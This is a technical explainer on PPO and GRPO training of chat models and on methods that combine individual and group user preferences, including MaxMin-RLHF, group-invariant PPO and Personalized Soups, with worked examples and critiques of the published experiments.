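# Optimising individual and group preferences together in PPO training of conversational language models

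## How PPO trains a chat model, and where user and group preferences can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. People compare the model's replies, a second model learns to score replies in a way that predicts their choices, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model towards replies with higher scores. For years, the algorithm used for chat models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and each reply received a single score that represented everyone's preferences.

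But some users prefer short answers and others long ones, and a person in distress may want advice or just sympathy. A small body of research therefore tries to train a model on the preferences of an individual user and a group of users together. Most of this work uses small research models, and several of the tasks, such as predicting a satisfaction score or picking the next film, are not open conversation. All of it starts from the ordinary RLHF procedure and changes one or two terms.

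### The three stages of training

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that can already continue text and train it on example conversations with good answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which amounts to raising the probability of each token of the answer, given everything before it. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy: the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. After this stage the policy imitates its examples. Nothing in the training so far bears on which of two plausible replies people would rather have.

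Comparisons supply that. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, then fit a reward model that gives every reply a score $r(x,y)$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with the choices:

$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either. If one scores 1 point higher, people pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is harmless when everyone shares one reward, but when each user has a separate reward, Anna's and Ben's comparisons don't show whether a score of 2 for her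 is worth more than a score of 1 for him.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. As Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) write it in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, the aim is a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

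Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy made after fine-tuning. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives a reply more probability than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

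Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop used for this aim. The policy writes a reply to a prompt from the training set, the reward model scores the reply, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same text. The score minus the penalty then determines a small update to the policy's parameters. The loop repeats, often for thousands of batches.

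### One PPO update in numbers

A score for a whole reply is a blunt signal, since a reply may have hundreds of tokens and only some of them made it good. PPO spreads the signal out. Each token bears its own share of the KL penalty, and the reward model's score counts at the last token. A value model, usually another copy of the language model, predicts from each point in the reply how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for that prediction, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before token $t$. The advantage of a token, meaning how much better it did than expected, is then

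$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. The other constant, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1.

Take an invented reply of three tokens with a reward-model score of 1.0, and set both constants to 1:

| Token | KL penalty | Reward $r_t$ | Prediction $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
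|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three advantages are positive, so the update makes all three tokens more likely. The predicted reward fell from 0.5 to 0.3 after the policy wrote the second token, which suggests that the token was a poor choice. With $\lambda = 0$, its advantage would be −0.2 and the update would make it less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, its advantage is positive because the reply as a whole turned out better than predicted. A lower $\lambda$ makes the advantages depend more on the value model's predictions and less on the outcome.

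How far should the update go? The answer that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, is the clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the third token had probability 0.10 under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and has an advantage of 0.6. Raising its probability to 0.12 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the token's contribution to the objective to 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. Raising it to 0.15 would give 0.90 without clipping, but the minimum stays at 0.72, so the token contributes no gradient above 0.12.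 If the advantage were −0.6, the token would contribute no gradient once its probability fell below 0.08. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, the full penalty still applies and lowers its probability. Clipping does not strictly limit how far a probability can move, because updates for other tokens can still raise this one past 0.12.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best penalty on KL distance from the previous policy averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random. These tests used tiny networks to control joints, so they are weak evidence about chat models, but language-model developers adopted the clipped form.

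PPO for chat thus restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it was at the start of each batch, so it can still change a lot over many batches. The KL penalty instead penalises distance from a fixed model, so it is the one to use for keeping a policy near a group's preferences.

PPO trains the value model alongside the policy, by reducing the squared error between the value model's predictions and the returns that followed. The value model adds substantially to PPO's memory use. It has to be held in memory along with the policy, the reference model and the reward model, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that it is usually about the same size as the policy.

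### GRPO, and how widely each method is used

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which appeared in 2024 in DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the clipped objective and drops the value model. For each prompt the policy writes several replies, the reply set, and each reply's advantage is its standing within that set:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $r_i$ is the reply's score, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the set.

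Four replies with scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot single out the token that spoiled an otherwise good answer. If all four replies get the same score, their advantages are all zero and the scores provide no training signal. Standard GRPO puts the KL penalty into the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the rewards. Lambert notes that GRPO usually needs many more replies per prompt than PPO does, because its baseline comes only from the other replies.

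By 2026 GRPO was a more common starting point for new research than PPO. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes PPO as having been the dominant approach and recent work as favouring methods without a value model. The best count comes from Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), which examined seven open-source training frameworks and found GRPO in all seven and PPO in six. Pan found no PPO in TRL, a library that its maker, Hugging Face, says is downloaded about 3 million times a month. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) names GRPO but not PPO among the stable trainers, and the library's documentation, *TRL*, lists a PPO trainer marked experimental. These sources show which methods the frameworks include, but they don't measure how often each method is used.

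Some developers still prefer PPO for training agents on long tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, chose PPO over GRPO partly because GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole session and so cannot penalise a single bad tool call. The *T1* (2026) project, which built an agent that works in a computer terminal, tried GRPO before settling on PPO. The GRPO agent solved 46 of 89 held-out tasks at both step 10 and step 20, but one short run is weak evidence. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO's value models distinguish good replies from bad ones but fail to track how prospects change within a reply. Token-by-token credit, PPO's main benefit, depends on that tracking. A single chat reply is short compared with an agent's session, so the arguments from long tasks apply only weakly to conversation.

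The abbreviations GRPO and GDPO each have more than one meaning. GRPO can stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, where the group is a set of replies written for one prompt, or for Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method whose groups are groups of people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO for Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which takes account of the user group a comparison came from. In Pan's catalogue, GDPO means a way of normalising several rewards separately before adding them. Pan also lists a different GDPO among the proposals that no framework accepted.

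### Why one reward learns the average

Suppose that for some prompt 80 of every 100 users prefer a short reply, A, and the other 20 prefer a long one, B. Everyone is firm about it. Each user contributes one comparison and the developers pool them all. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula means maximising

$$0.8 \log \sigma(d) + 0.2 \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big),$$

which peaks where $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, at $d = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The fitted reward describes a person who picks the short reply four times in five. There is no such person in the data. Eighty people always pick it and twenty never do. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons would only pin down the 0.8 more exactly, because the reward model's input is a prompt and a reply, with nothing about who is asking.

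PPO then makes things worse for the twenty. A has the higher score, so with a small $\beta$ the policy writes A nearly every time, and a preference held by a fifth of users gets close to none of the replies. A larger $\beta$ keeps more of the reference model's variety, but the policy hands that variety out without regard to who would like it. (The 2024 paper on MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains for the worst-served group, proves a general limit of this kind.)

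The pooled reward averages people's choices, which are a poor record of how much they care. Suppose the eighty slightly prefer A, scoring it 0.6 above B, while the twenty strongly dislike it, scoring it 4 below B. The eighty pick A about 65% of the time and the twenty about 2%, so A wins the pooled comparisons by 52 to 48. Yet the average difference in the users' own scores, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.32, favours B.

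One remedy is to fit a reward for each cluster of similar users. Shashidhar and colleagues present this as a compromise between a reward for every user, which is impractical, and a single reward, which assumes that all users agree. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 21 annotators and a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The pooled reward model picked the summary the annotator had preferred 52.1% of the time, and the models for two clusters did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. The gain is at most about one percentage point over a baseline barely above chance, and they report no error bars, so the result only weakly supports the argument above.

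### Three things "group preference" can mean

A user group is a set of people with similar preferences or a shared attribute, either defined in advance or found by clustering. Papers that use such groups in training can have quite different purposes, and the differences matter most when the user and the group disagree.

Sometimes the group is evidence about a person. A nurse who works nights opens a chat for the first time and asks about sleep, and the system has her occupation and nothing else to go on. If other night-shift nurses liked brief, practical answers, a brief, practical answer is a sensible guess. As her own ratings come in, the guess should give way to them. A simple estimate of her taste is

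$$\frac{n \times (\text{her average}) + k \times (\text{group average})}{n + k},$$

with $n$ the number of ratings she has given and $k$ a constant for how far to trust the group. With $k = 5$ the group supplies the whole estimate at the start and a fifth of it after twenty ratings. If she turns out to differ from other nurses, the guess was wrong and she was right.

The nurse shares one set of model parameters with many other users, so an update that suits her may make replies worse for them. More data about her does not remove that conflict. Training can therefore involve both an individual reward, which scores how well a reply suits her, and a group reward, which scores how well it suits a set of users taken together. Computing the group reward requires an aggregation rule, a formula that combines several people's rewards into one number, such as their average or their minimum. Choosing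 between these rules is a decision about fairness that the developer has to make, however many ratings are available.

Some limits apply to every user. The nurse might give top marks to a reply that explains how to take three times the permitted dose of a sleeping pill, but a developer may rule out such replies for everyone. Mathematically, the limit is a constraint, so training maximises the individual reward only among replies that stay within it. If the limit were a term in a weighted sum instead, a strong enough personal preference could outweigh it.

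A group weight that shrinks as the system learns about the user is suitable for predicting her preferences but not for protecting other people, and no finite weight can fully replace a hard limit.

### Four places where a preference can enter

Whatever the group stands for, its preference has to reach the policy through some term in the training. There are four candidates: the reward, the reference model, the normalisation of the advantage, and information about the user given to the policy. With $u$ for the user and $g$ for the user group, they fit into the earlier formulas like this:

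$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{u,g}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref},\,g}(y \mid x)} \right], \qquad A = \frac{r_{u,g} - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

The reward determines what counts as a good reply, so it is the obvious place for user and group preferences to enter. Developers can fit a separate reward for each user or cluster of users, or combine an individual and a group reward by some rule.

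Changing the reference model is more like changing the policy's default behaviour. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) fine-tunes one reference model on a majority of users and another on a minority, then applies a KL penalty when the policy departs from whichever model fits the dialogue. The policy in this paper predicts a user's satisfaction score and does not hold the conversation. It departs from the group's reference model only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The size of the penalty depends on the KL coefficient, and if that is zero, the group's reference model has no effect. Practice elsewhere has been moving away from the penalty. Pan reports that TRL sets the coefficient to zero by default and that 4 of 13 technical reports on large open models describe training without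 the KL term.

The normalisation of the advantage is a less obvious place for group preferences to enter. Ordinary GRPO compares a reply's reward with those of the other replies in its set. Wang and colleagues instead compare it with the past rewards of the user's preference group, subtracting their mean $\mu_g$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_g$. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, a standard result that Lambert sets out. Dividing by $\sigma_g$, however, changes the balance between groups. A 0.1 improvement in reward raises the advantage by 1 in a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, but by only 0.2 in a group where it is 0.5.

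Lastly, the policy can receive information about the user, as a written profile, a group label or a learned vector. Wang and colleagues do this too. Without this information, the policy has a single distribution of replies for each prompt, and changes at the other three places can only shift the compromise that everybody gets. The reward must also differ between users. In the 80/20 example, a policy that receives each user's profile but trains on the pooled reward is still rewarded for giving all hundred users the short reply, including the twenty who prefer the long one, because the pooled score favours A whoever is asking.

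## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-served group

When each user group has its own reward, every reply receives several reward values, but a PPO update needs only one. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early solution, which trains on the reward of whichever group the policy currently serves least well. They also set out to prove that a single pooled reward must fail some groups. The proof covers less than the word "impossibility" in its title suggests, and the experiments are small, but later work on group preferences often uses the method as a baseline.

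### How far a pooled reward is from each group

Take a prompt with two candidate replies, and let $p_u$ be the distribution of choices between them in user group $u$. Chakraborty and colleagues define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their distributions:

$$\text{Diversity}(i,j) = \text{TV}(p_i, p_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |p_i(z) - p_j(z)|.$$

The sum runs over the two possible choices, so the distance is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking the first reply. If one group picks the short reply 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, their diversity is 0.8.

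A reward fitted to all groups' comparisons reproduces the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$, where $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the data and $p_u$ is its probability of preferring a given reply. Suppose 80% of the data comes from a group that picks the short reply with probability 0.9, and the rest from a group that picks it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is 0.16 from the majority's probability and 0.64 from the minority's.

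The paper's first lemma turns this distance between choices into a distance between reward models. It assumes that every reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \phi \cdot \psi(x,y)$, with the same features $\psi$ for all groups and only the weights $\phi$ differing. If no feature vector is longer than $D$, then

$$\|\phi_{\text{pooled}} - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \text{Diversity}(u,j) - \max_{k \neq u} \text{Diversity}(k,j).$$

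Here $j$ is another group, used for comparison. The $4D$ comes from a limit on how fast a Bradley–Terry probability can change with the weights, so if the choices differ by a lot, the weights must differ too. With two groups the subtracted term is zero, so in the example $\epsilon$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority, which are the distances above. The lemma already assumes unlimited data.

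The bound is only useful when $\epsilon$ is positive, and for some groups it isn't. Imagine three groups of equal size that pick the short reply 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The pooled probability is 50%, which suits the middle group perfectly, and for that group $\epsilon$ is negative. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore state the result for a minority that stands further from the comparison group than anyone else does. (The published version also repairs an error in the lemma's proof, which they credit Rui Yang and Han Zhao with finding.)

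### What the theorem proves

The theorem carries the mismatch through to the policy. Write $F_u(\pi)$ for the usual aim of RLHF, expected reward minus the KL penalty, computed with group $u$'s own reward. The alignment gap is the amount of $F_u$ that the group loses when it gets the best policy for the pooled reward instead of the best policy for itself. The stated bound is

$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pooled}}) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,(1-\eta(u)) \times \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}.$$

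The proof uses the exact form of the best policy for a reward $r$ under a KL penalty, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, normalised to sum to 1. Different rewards therefore lead to different policies, and any policy other than the group's own best one must score lower on $F_u$. The lemma then gives a lower bound on the difference in rewards.

That last step contains a slip. The proof squares the distance between the weights, so the lemma should contribute $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$, but the printed bound leaves out the squares. In the running example, the factor for the minority should be about 0.41 instead of 0.64. The gap still exists, but the formula overstates its guaranteed size.

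That guaranteed size is tiny anyway. The constant $L_\pi$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives to any reply. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the bound shrinks in proportion. The other constant, $\lambda_\psi$, is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it is zero if any feature is redundant. For a real chat model, the theorem therefore shows that a distinctive group loses something, but not whether the loss is large enough to notice.

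The theorem also leaves several remedies open. A policy that is given the user's group and trained on that group's reward can close the gap completely, but no single policy without that information can, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The theorem is an argument against pooling, and it supports maximising the minimum group reward no more than it supports maximising, say, an equally weighted average of the groups' rewards.

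### Finding the groups, then training for the lowest

Developers rarely know which group each annotator belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF finds out with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting several models to data without labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

- It assigns each person to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
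- It refits each reward model on the comparisons of the people now assigned to it.

A few comparisons can be enough to assign a person to a group. If one reward model gives each of a person's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each of them 0.4, the products are about 0.028 and 0.0001. Each person is assigned to only one group, even if their tastes are mixed.

With the reward models fixed, the second stage looks for

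$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Before each update, the algorithm estimates the policy's expected reward under every group's reward model and picks the group with the lowest. It then runs an ordinary PPO update with that group's reward instead of the pooled one. The chosen group may change from one update to the next.

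Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of users are in the majority group. Reply A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, reply B is worth the reverse, and the KL penalty is negligible. Maximising the average over users leads to a policy that always writes A, so the minority gets 0. Maximising the minimum leads to a policy that writes each reply half the time, which gives both groups 0.5 but lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.5. If there is also a compromise reply worth 0.6 to everyone, maximising the minimum leads to a policy that always writes it, while maximising the average still favours A. The minimum rule doesn't depend on group size, so a minority of 1% would have the same influence as one of 20%.

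The rule requires a common zero point for the groups' scores, which the comparisons can't supply. Adding 10 to every score from one group's reward model would stop that group from ever having the lowest reward. The published algorithm doesn't put the groups' scores on a common scale. Subtracting each group's average score under the reference model would set a common zero point, but the developer would still have to decide whether a gain of 1 means the same in every group.

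### Film reviews and simulated users

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews based on IMDb data. The preferences were simulated. A majority group (80%) preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and a minority group (20%) preferred short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long-winded reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, according to plots of the scores that generated the preferences. This is an easy case because a review can be both, and each group cared little about the other's criterion, so neither had to give anything up.

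The larger experiment used conflicting preferences. Its base model was Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, each following one of six instructions arranged in three opposing pairs: answers a primary-school pupil could follow or answers only a PhD student in the field could follow; concise or thorough answers; and friendly, funny answers or unfriendly ones. Each instruction had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

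Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how a pooled reward model's accuracy changes as one group becomes rarer. When the pupil and PhD groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the PhD group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority was 71.6%. PPO on that reward would therefore push the policy away from what the minority wants. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging under-serves minorities, again using controlled data and changing only the reward-learning stage.

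Expectation-maximisation put every user in the right group after four rounds. This was a favourable test, because the groups followed plainly opposed instructions. The policies then answered 50 prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the base model's from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Group | MaxMin | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, 10:1 |
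|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil level (majority) | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| PhD level (minority) | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| Concise (majority) | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| Thorough (minority) | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Friendly (majority) | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

An earlier abstract reported gains of over 16% in average win rate and over 33% for minority groups. The published abstract omits both figures, but the results contain close matches. The PhD group's win rate rises from 45.08% to 60.00%, a gain of 15 percentage points, or 33% in relative terms. The average for that pair of groups rises from 50.1% to 58.75%, a relative gain of 17%. Both gains come from the most favourable pair, and the relative gains for the other two minority groups are 22% and 23%.

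These figures come from an unfair comparison. The 10:1 baseline trained on skewed data, while MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal numbers of users from each group, since the paper describes no other split for it and reports one result per pair. Against a pooled reward that also had equal groups, the gains for the minorities are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. Still, all six groups scored highest with MaxMin-RLHF in these two comparisons, which is mildly encouraging.

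### When the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes to test what happens when the minority's own data is scarce. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share shrank. It needed a minority share of about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used, to bring the minority near parity with the majority.

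The minimum rule ignores the groups' sizes, so the problem must come from the reward models. A small group supplies few comparisons, which makes its reward model inaccurate, and PPO then trains the policy on a poor estimate of the minority's preferences. In a variant where the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both short and positive, the minority's average score fell from 0.673 at a 20% share to 0.590 at 1%. A policy trained with the same rule on the true preferences scored 0.808.

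Mukherjee and colleagues address this by letting the groups share part of the reward model. A common layer learns from everyone's comparisons, and each group has only a small set of its own weights. This raised the minority's score to 0.687 at a 1% share and 0.725 at 20%. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted long, Socratic explanations, the common layer helped when the minority's share was 10% or less but did slightly worse than separate models at 15% and 20%. A group with enough data of its own may gain little from data that mostly reflects other people's tastes.

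### What the minimum leaves out

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, object that each update uses only the worst-served group's reward, and that learning may stall once that group improves. When they ranked survey answers by country, the minimum rule did somewhat better than the average for the worst-served group but lowered the overall score. In MaxMin-RLHF's defence, as soon as the worst-served group overtakes another, that other group supplies the reward, so several groups can take turns over many updates.

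This defence has a mathematical version. If the policy can be any distribution over replies, the policy that maximises the minimum also maximises some weighted sum of the groups' rewards, minus the KL penalty. Only the groups that share the lowest reward at the end can have positive weights. In the example with replies A and B, each group has a weight of a half. Taking turns is a way to find those weights without setting them beforehand.

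The defence fails when one group stays at the bottom throughout. Suppose its reward is stuck at 0.3, while another group's could rise from 0.5 to 0.9 without affecting the first. The minimum would stay at 0.3, so the rule doesn't reward the improvement, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model even favours leaving the second group at 0.5. A reward model with a badly placed zero point could also keep a group at the bottom, even if its members were perfectly content. Adding some of the average reward to the objective would restore the incentive to help other groups, but it would also add a weight to choose.

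MaxMin-RLHF settles conflicts between groups but has no way to settle a conflict between a user and her group. It uses her comparisons only to help assign her to a group and to fit that group's reward model. If the night-shift nurse from the earlier example joins a group that likes brief answers, her preference for detail on medical questions counts as noise in that group's data. The policy also receives no information about who she is, so she gets the same distribution of replies as everyone else.

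### Group-invariant PPO

A related method from the year before also evens out performance between groups, but its groups are sets of prompts and replies. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, started from the observation that PPO tends to collect easy rewards quickly and neglect harder examples. Nobody labels the examples as easy or hard. A small classifier on top of PPO's value model sorts them, usually into two groups, and training adjusts the classifier to make the difference in performance between the groups as large as possible. The policy trains against it, maximising

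$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_M),$$

where $R_g$ is the average return in group $g$. The variance would also fall if the policy simply got worse on easy examples, and only the first term discourages that.

Zheng and colleagues also vary the KL penalty, multiplying its coefficient by the probability that an example belongs to the better-performing group. With their coefficient of 0.05, the effective coefficient is 0.045 for an example that is 90% likely to be in that group and 0.005 for one that is 10% likely. The policy can therefore move further from the reference model on hard examples, while the stronger penalty on easy ones guards against text that exploits flaws in the reward model.

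They tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using real dialogue and human judges. Against PPO with an ordinary KL penalty, it won 38.7% of comparisons on harmful prompts and lost 25.8%, and on requests for help it won 28.5% and lost 10.8%. The rest were ties. Most of the gain came from the variance term. With GPT-4 as judge, the full method won 40.4% and lost 25.9% on harmful prompts, compared with 35.2% and 28.5% without the varying penalty, and 31.1% and 30.1% without the variance term. The weight on the variance term has to be small. The method did best at 0.01, and at 1 it lost to ordinary PPO on harmful prompts and on summaries.

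None of this protects a minority of users, because the reward is still pooled. A reply that the majority likes and the minority hates gets a high score, and the classifier will label it an easy example. Zheng and colleagues also tested the worst-group objective directly, keeping their automatically found groups but training for the lowest group's return instead of penalising the variance. With GPT-4 as judge, this version won 20.9% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on requests for help and lost 13.6%, while their own method won 29.5% and lost about 7%. Training for the worst group beat ordinary PPO on all three tasks, but by a smaller margin than the variance penalty, which keeps every group's return in the objective at each update.

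## Personalized Soups and Personalized RLHF: a separate reward for each user

MaxMin-RLHF and group-invariant PPO give every user the same distribution of replies. Answering the night-shift nurse differently from her colleagues requires an individual reward, but one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to fit a reward model from scratch. Every practical method therefore shares something between users. Personalized Soups shares a short list of preferences, and each user picks from it. Personalized RLHF shares nearly the whole model and learns a small set of numbers for each person.

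### Choosing preferences from a menu

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a user by three choices: pupil or PhD level, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. These give eight kinds of user. Users declare their choices, so the system doesn't have to infer them from behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues later gave the same opposing pairs of instructions to their simulated annotators.

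The policy was the chat model Tulu-7B. A larger version, Tulu-30B, generated pairs of replies to 10,000 prompts, each pair written to suit one of the six preferences, and GPT-4 chose the reply that fitted the preference better. The reward model was also trained on comparisons with a neutral reply and a bad one, because training it only on pairs of good replies made PPO less robust.

Jang and colleagues tried two ways to serve a user who has made all three choices. Prompted-MORL (the letters stand for multi-objective reinforcement learning) trains one policy on all eight combinations. The user's preferences $p_1, p_2, p_3$ go into the prompt, a single reward model scores the reply against each of them separately, and PPO trains on the average:

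$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[R(x,p_1,y) + R(x,p_2,y) + R(x,p_3,y)\big].$$

A reply can therefore make up for ignoring one preference by doing very well on the other two. A separate reward model for each preference gave worse results, which Jang and colleagues suspect is because the scores were on different scales. MaxMin-RLHF has the same weakness.

The other method, Personalized Soups, runs PPO six times, once for each preference. When a user arrives, it takes the three policies that match her choices and averages their parameters:

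$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

All the policies start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, so each $\theta_i$ is $\theta_0 + \Delta_i$, and the merged policy is $\theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\Delta_i$. With equal weights, the merged policy receives a third of each of the three changes. No reward model scores its replies during training, so the method relies on the changes not interfering with one another. Its advantage is that it needs less training when there are many dimensions. Ten two-way dimensions would need 20 policies, whereas Prompted-MORL would have to train on 1,024 combinations to cover them all.

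### Two judges, two winners

The test used 50 prompts for each of the eight kinds of user. A judge compared two replies on each dimension separately, and the reply that won more dimensions won the comparison. The table gives each method's average win rate (%) against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, unchanged | 44.04 | 42.36 |
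| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.23 | 55.29 |

In direct comparisons between the two PPO methods, GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups 53.04% of the time, while the 24 crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL 56.21% of the time. GPT-4's figure comes from at most 400 comparisons, which puts it about one standard error from a tie. GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models, so it was hardly an independent judge. The human result deserves more weight, though both methods' results may be slightly inflated because Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to select the highest-reward saved version of each policy and to test it.

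Personalisation also reduced general helpfulness compared with ordinary RLHF, which did best when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness and ignored the user's preferences. The two personalised methods were about level with the original Tulu-7B.

Merging worked better when new preferences were added. With "sassy" and "sarcastic" as extra styles, there were 16 combinations of preferences. Personalized Soups needed only two more PPO runs, while Prompted-MORL had to train again on all 16. GPT-4 preferred the merged policies 59.06% of the time.

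In both methods, the individual reward is a combination of rewards that everyone shares. Two users who make the same three choices get the same policy, and a preference that isn't among the options has no effect. The nurse wants brief answers except on medical questions, and no combination of the six instructions expresses that.

### Learning a vector for each person

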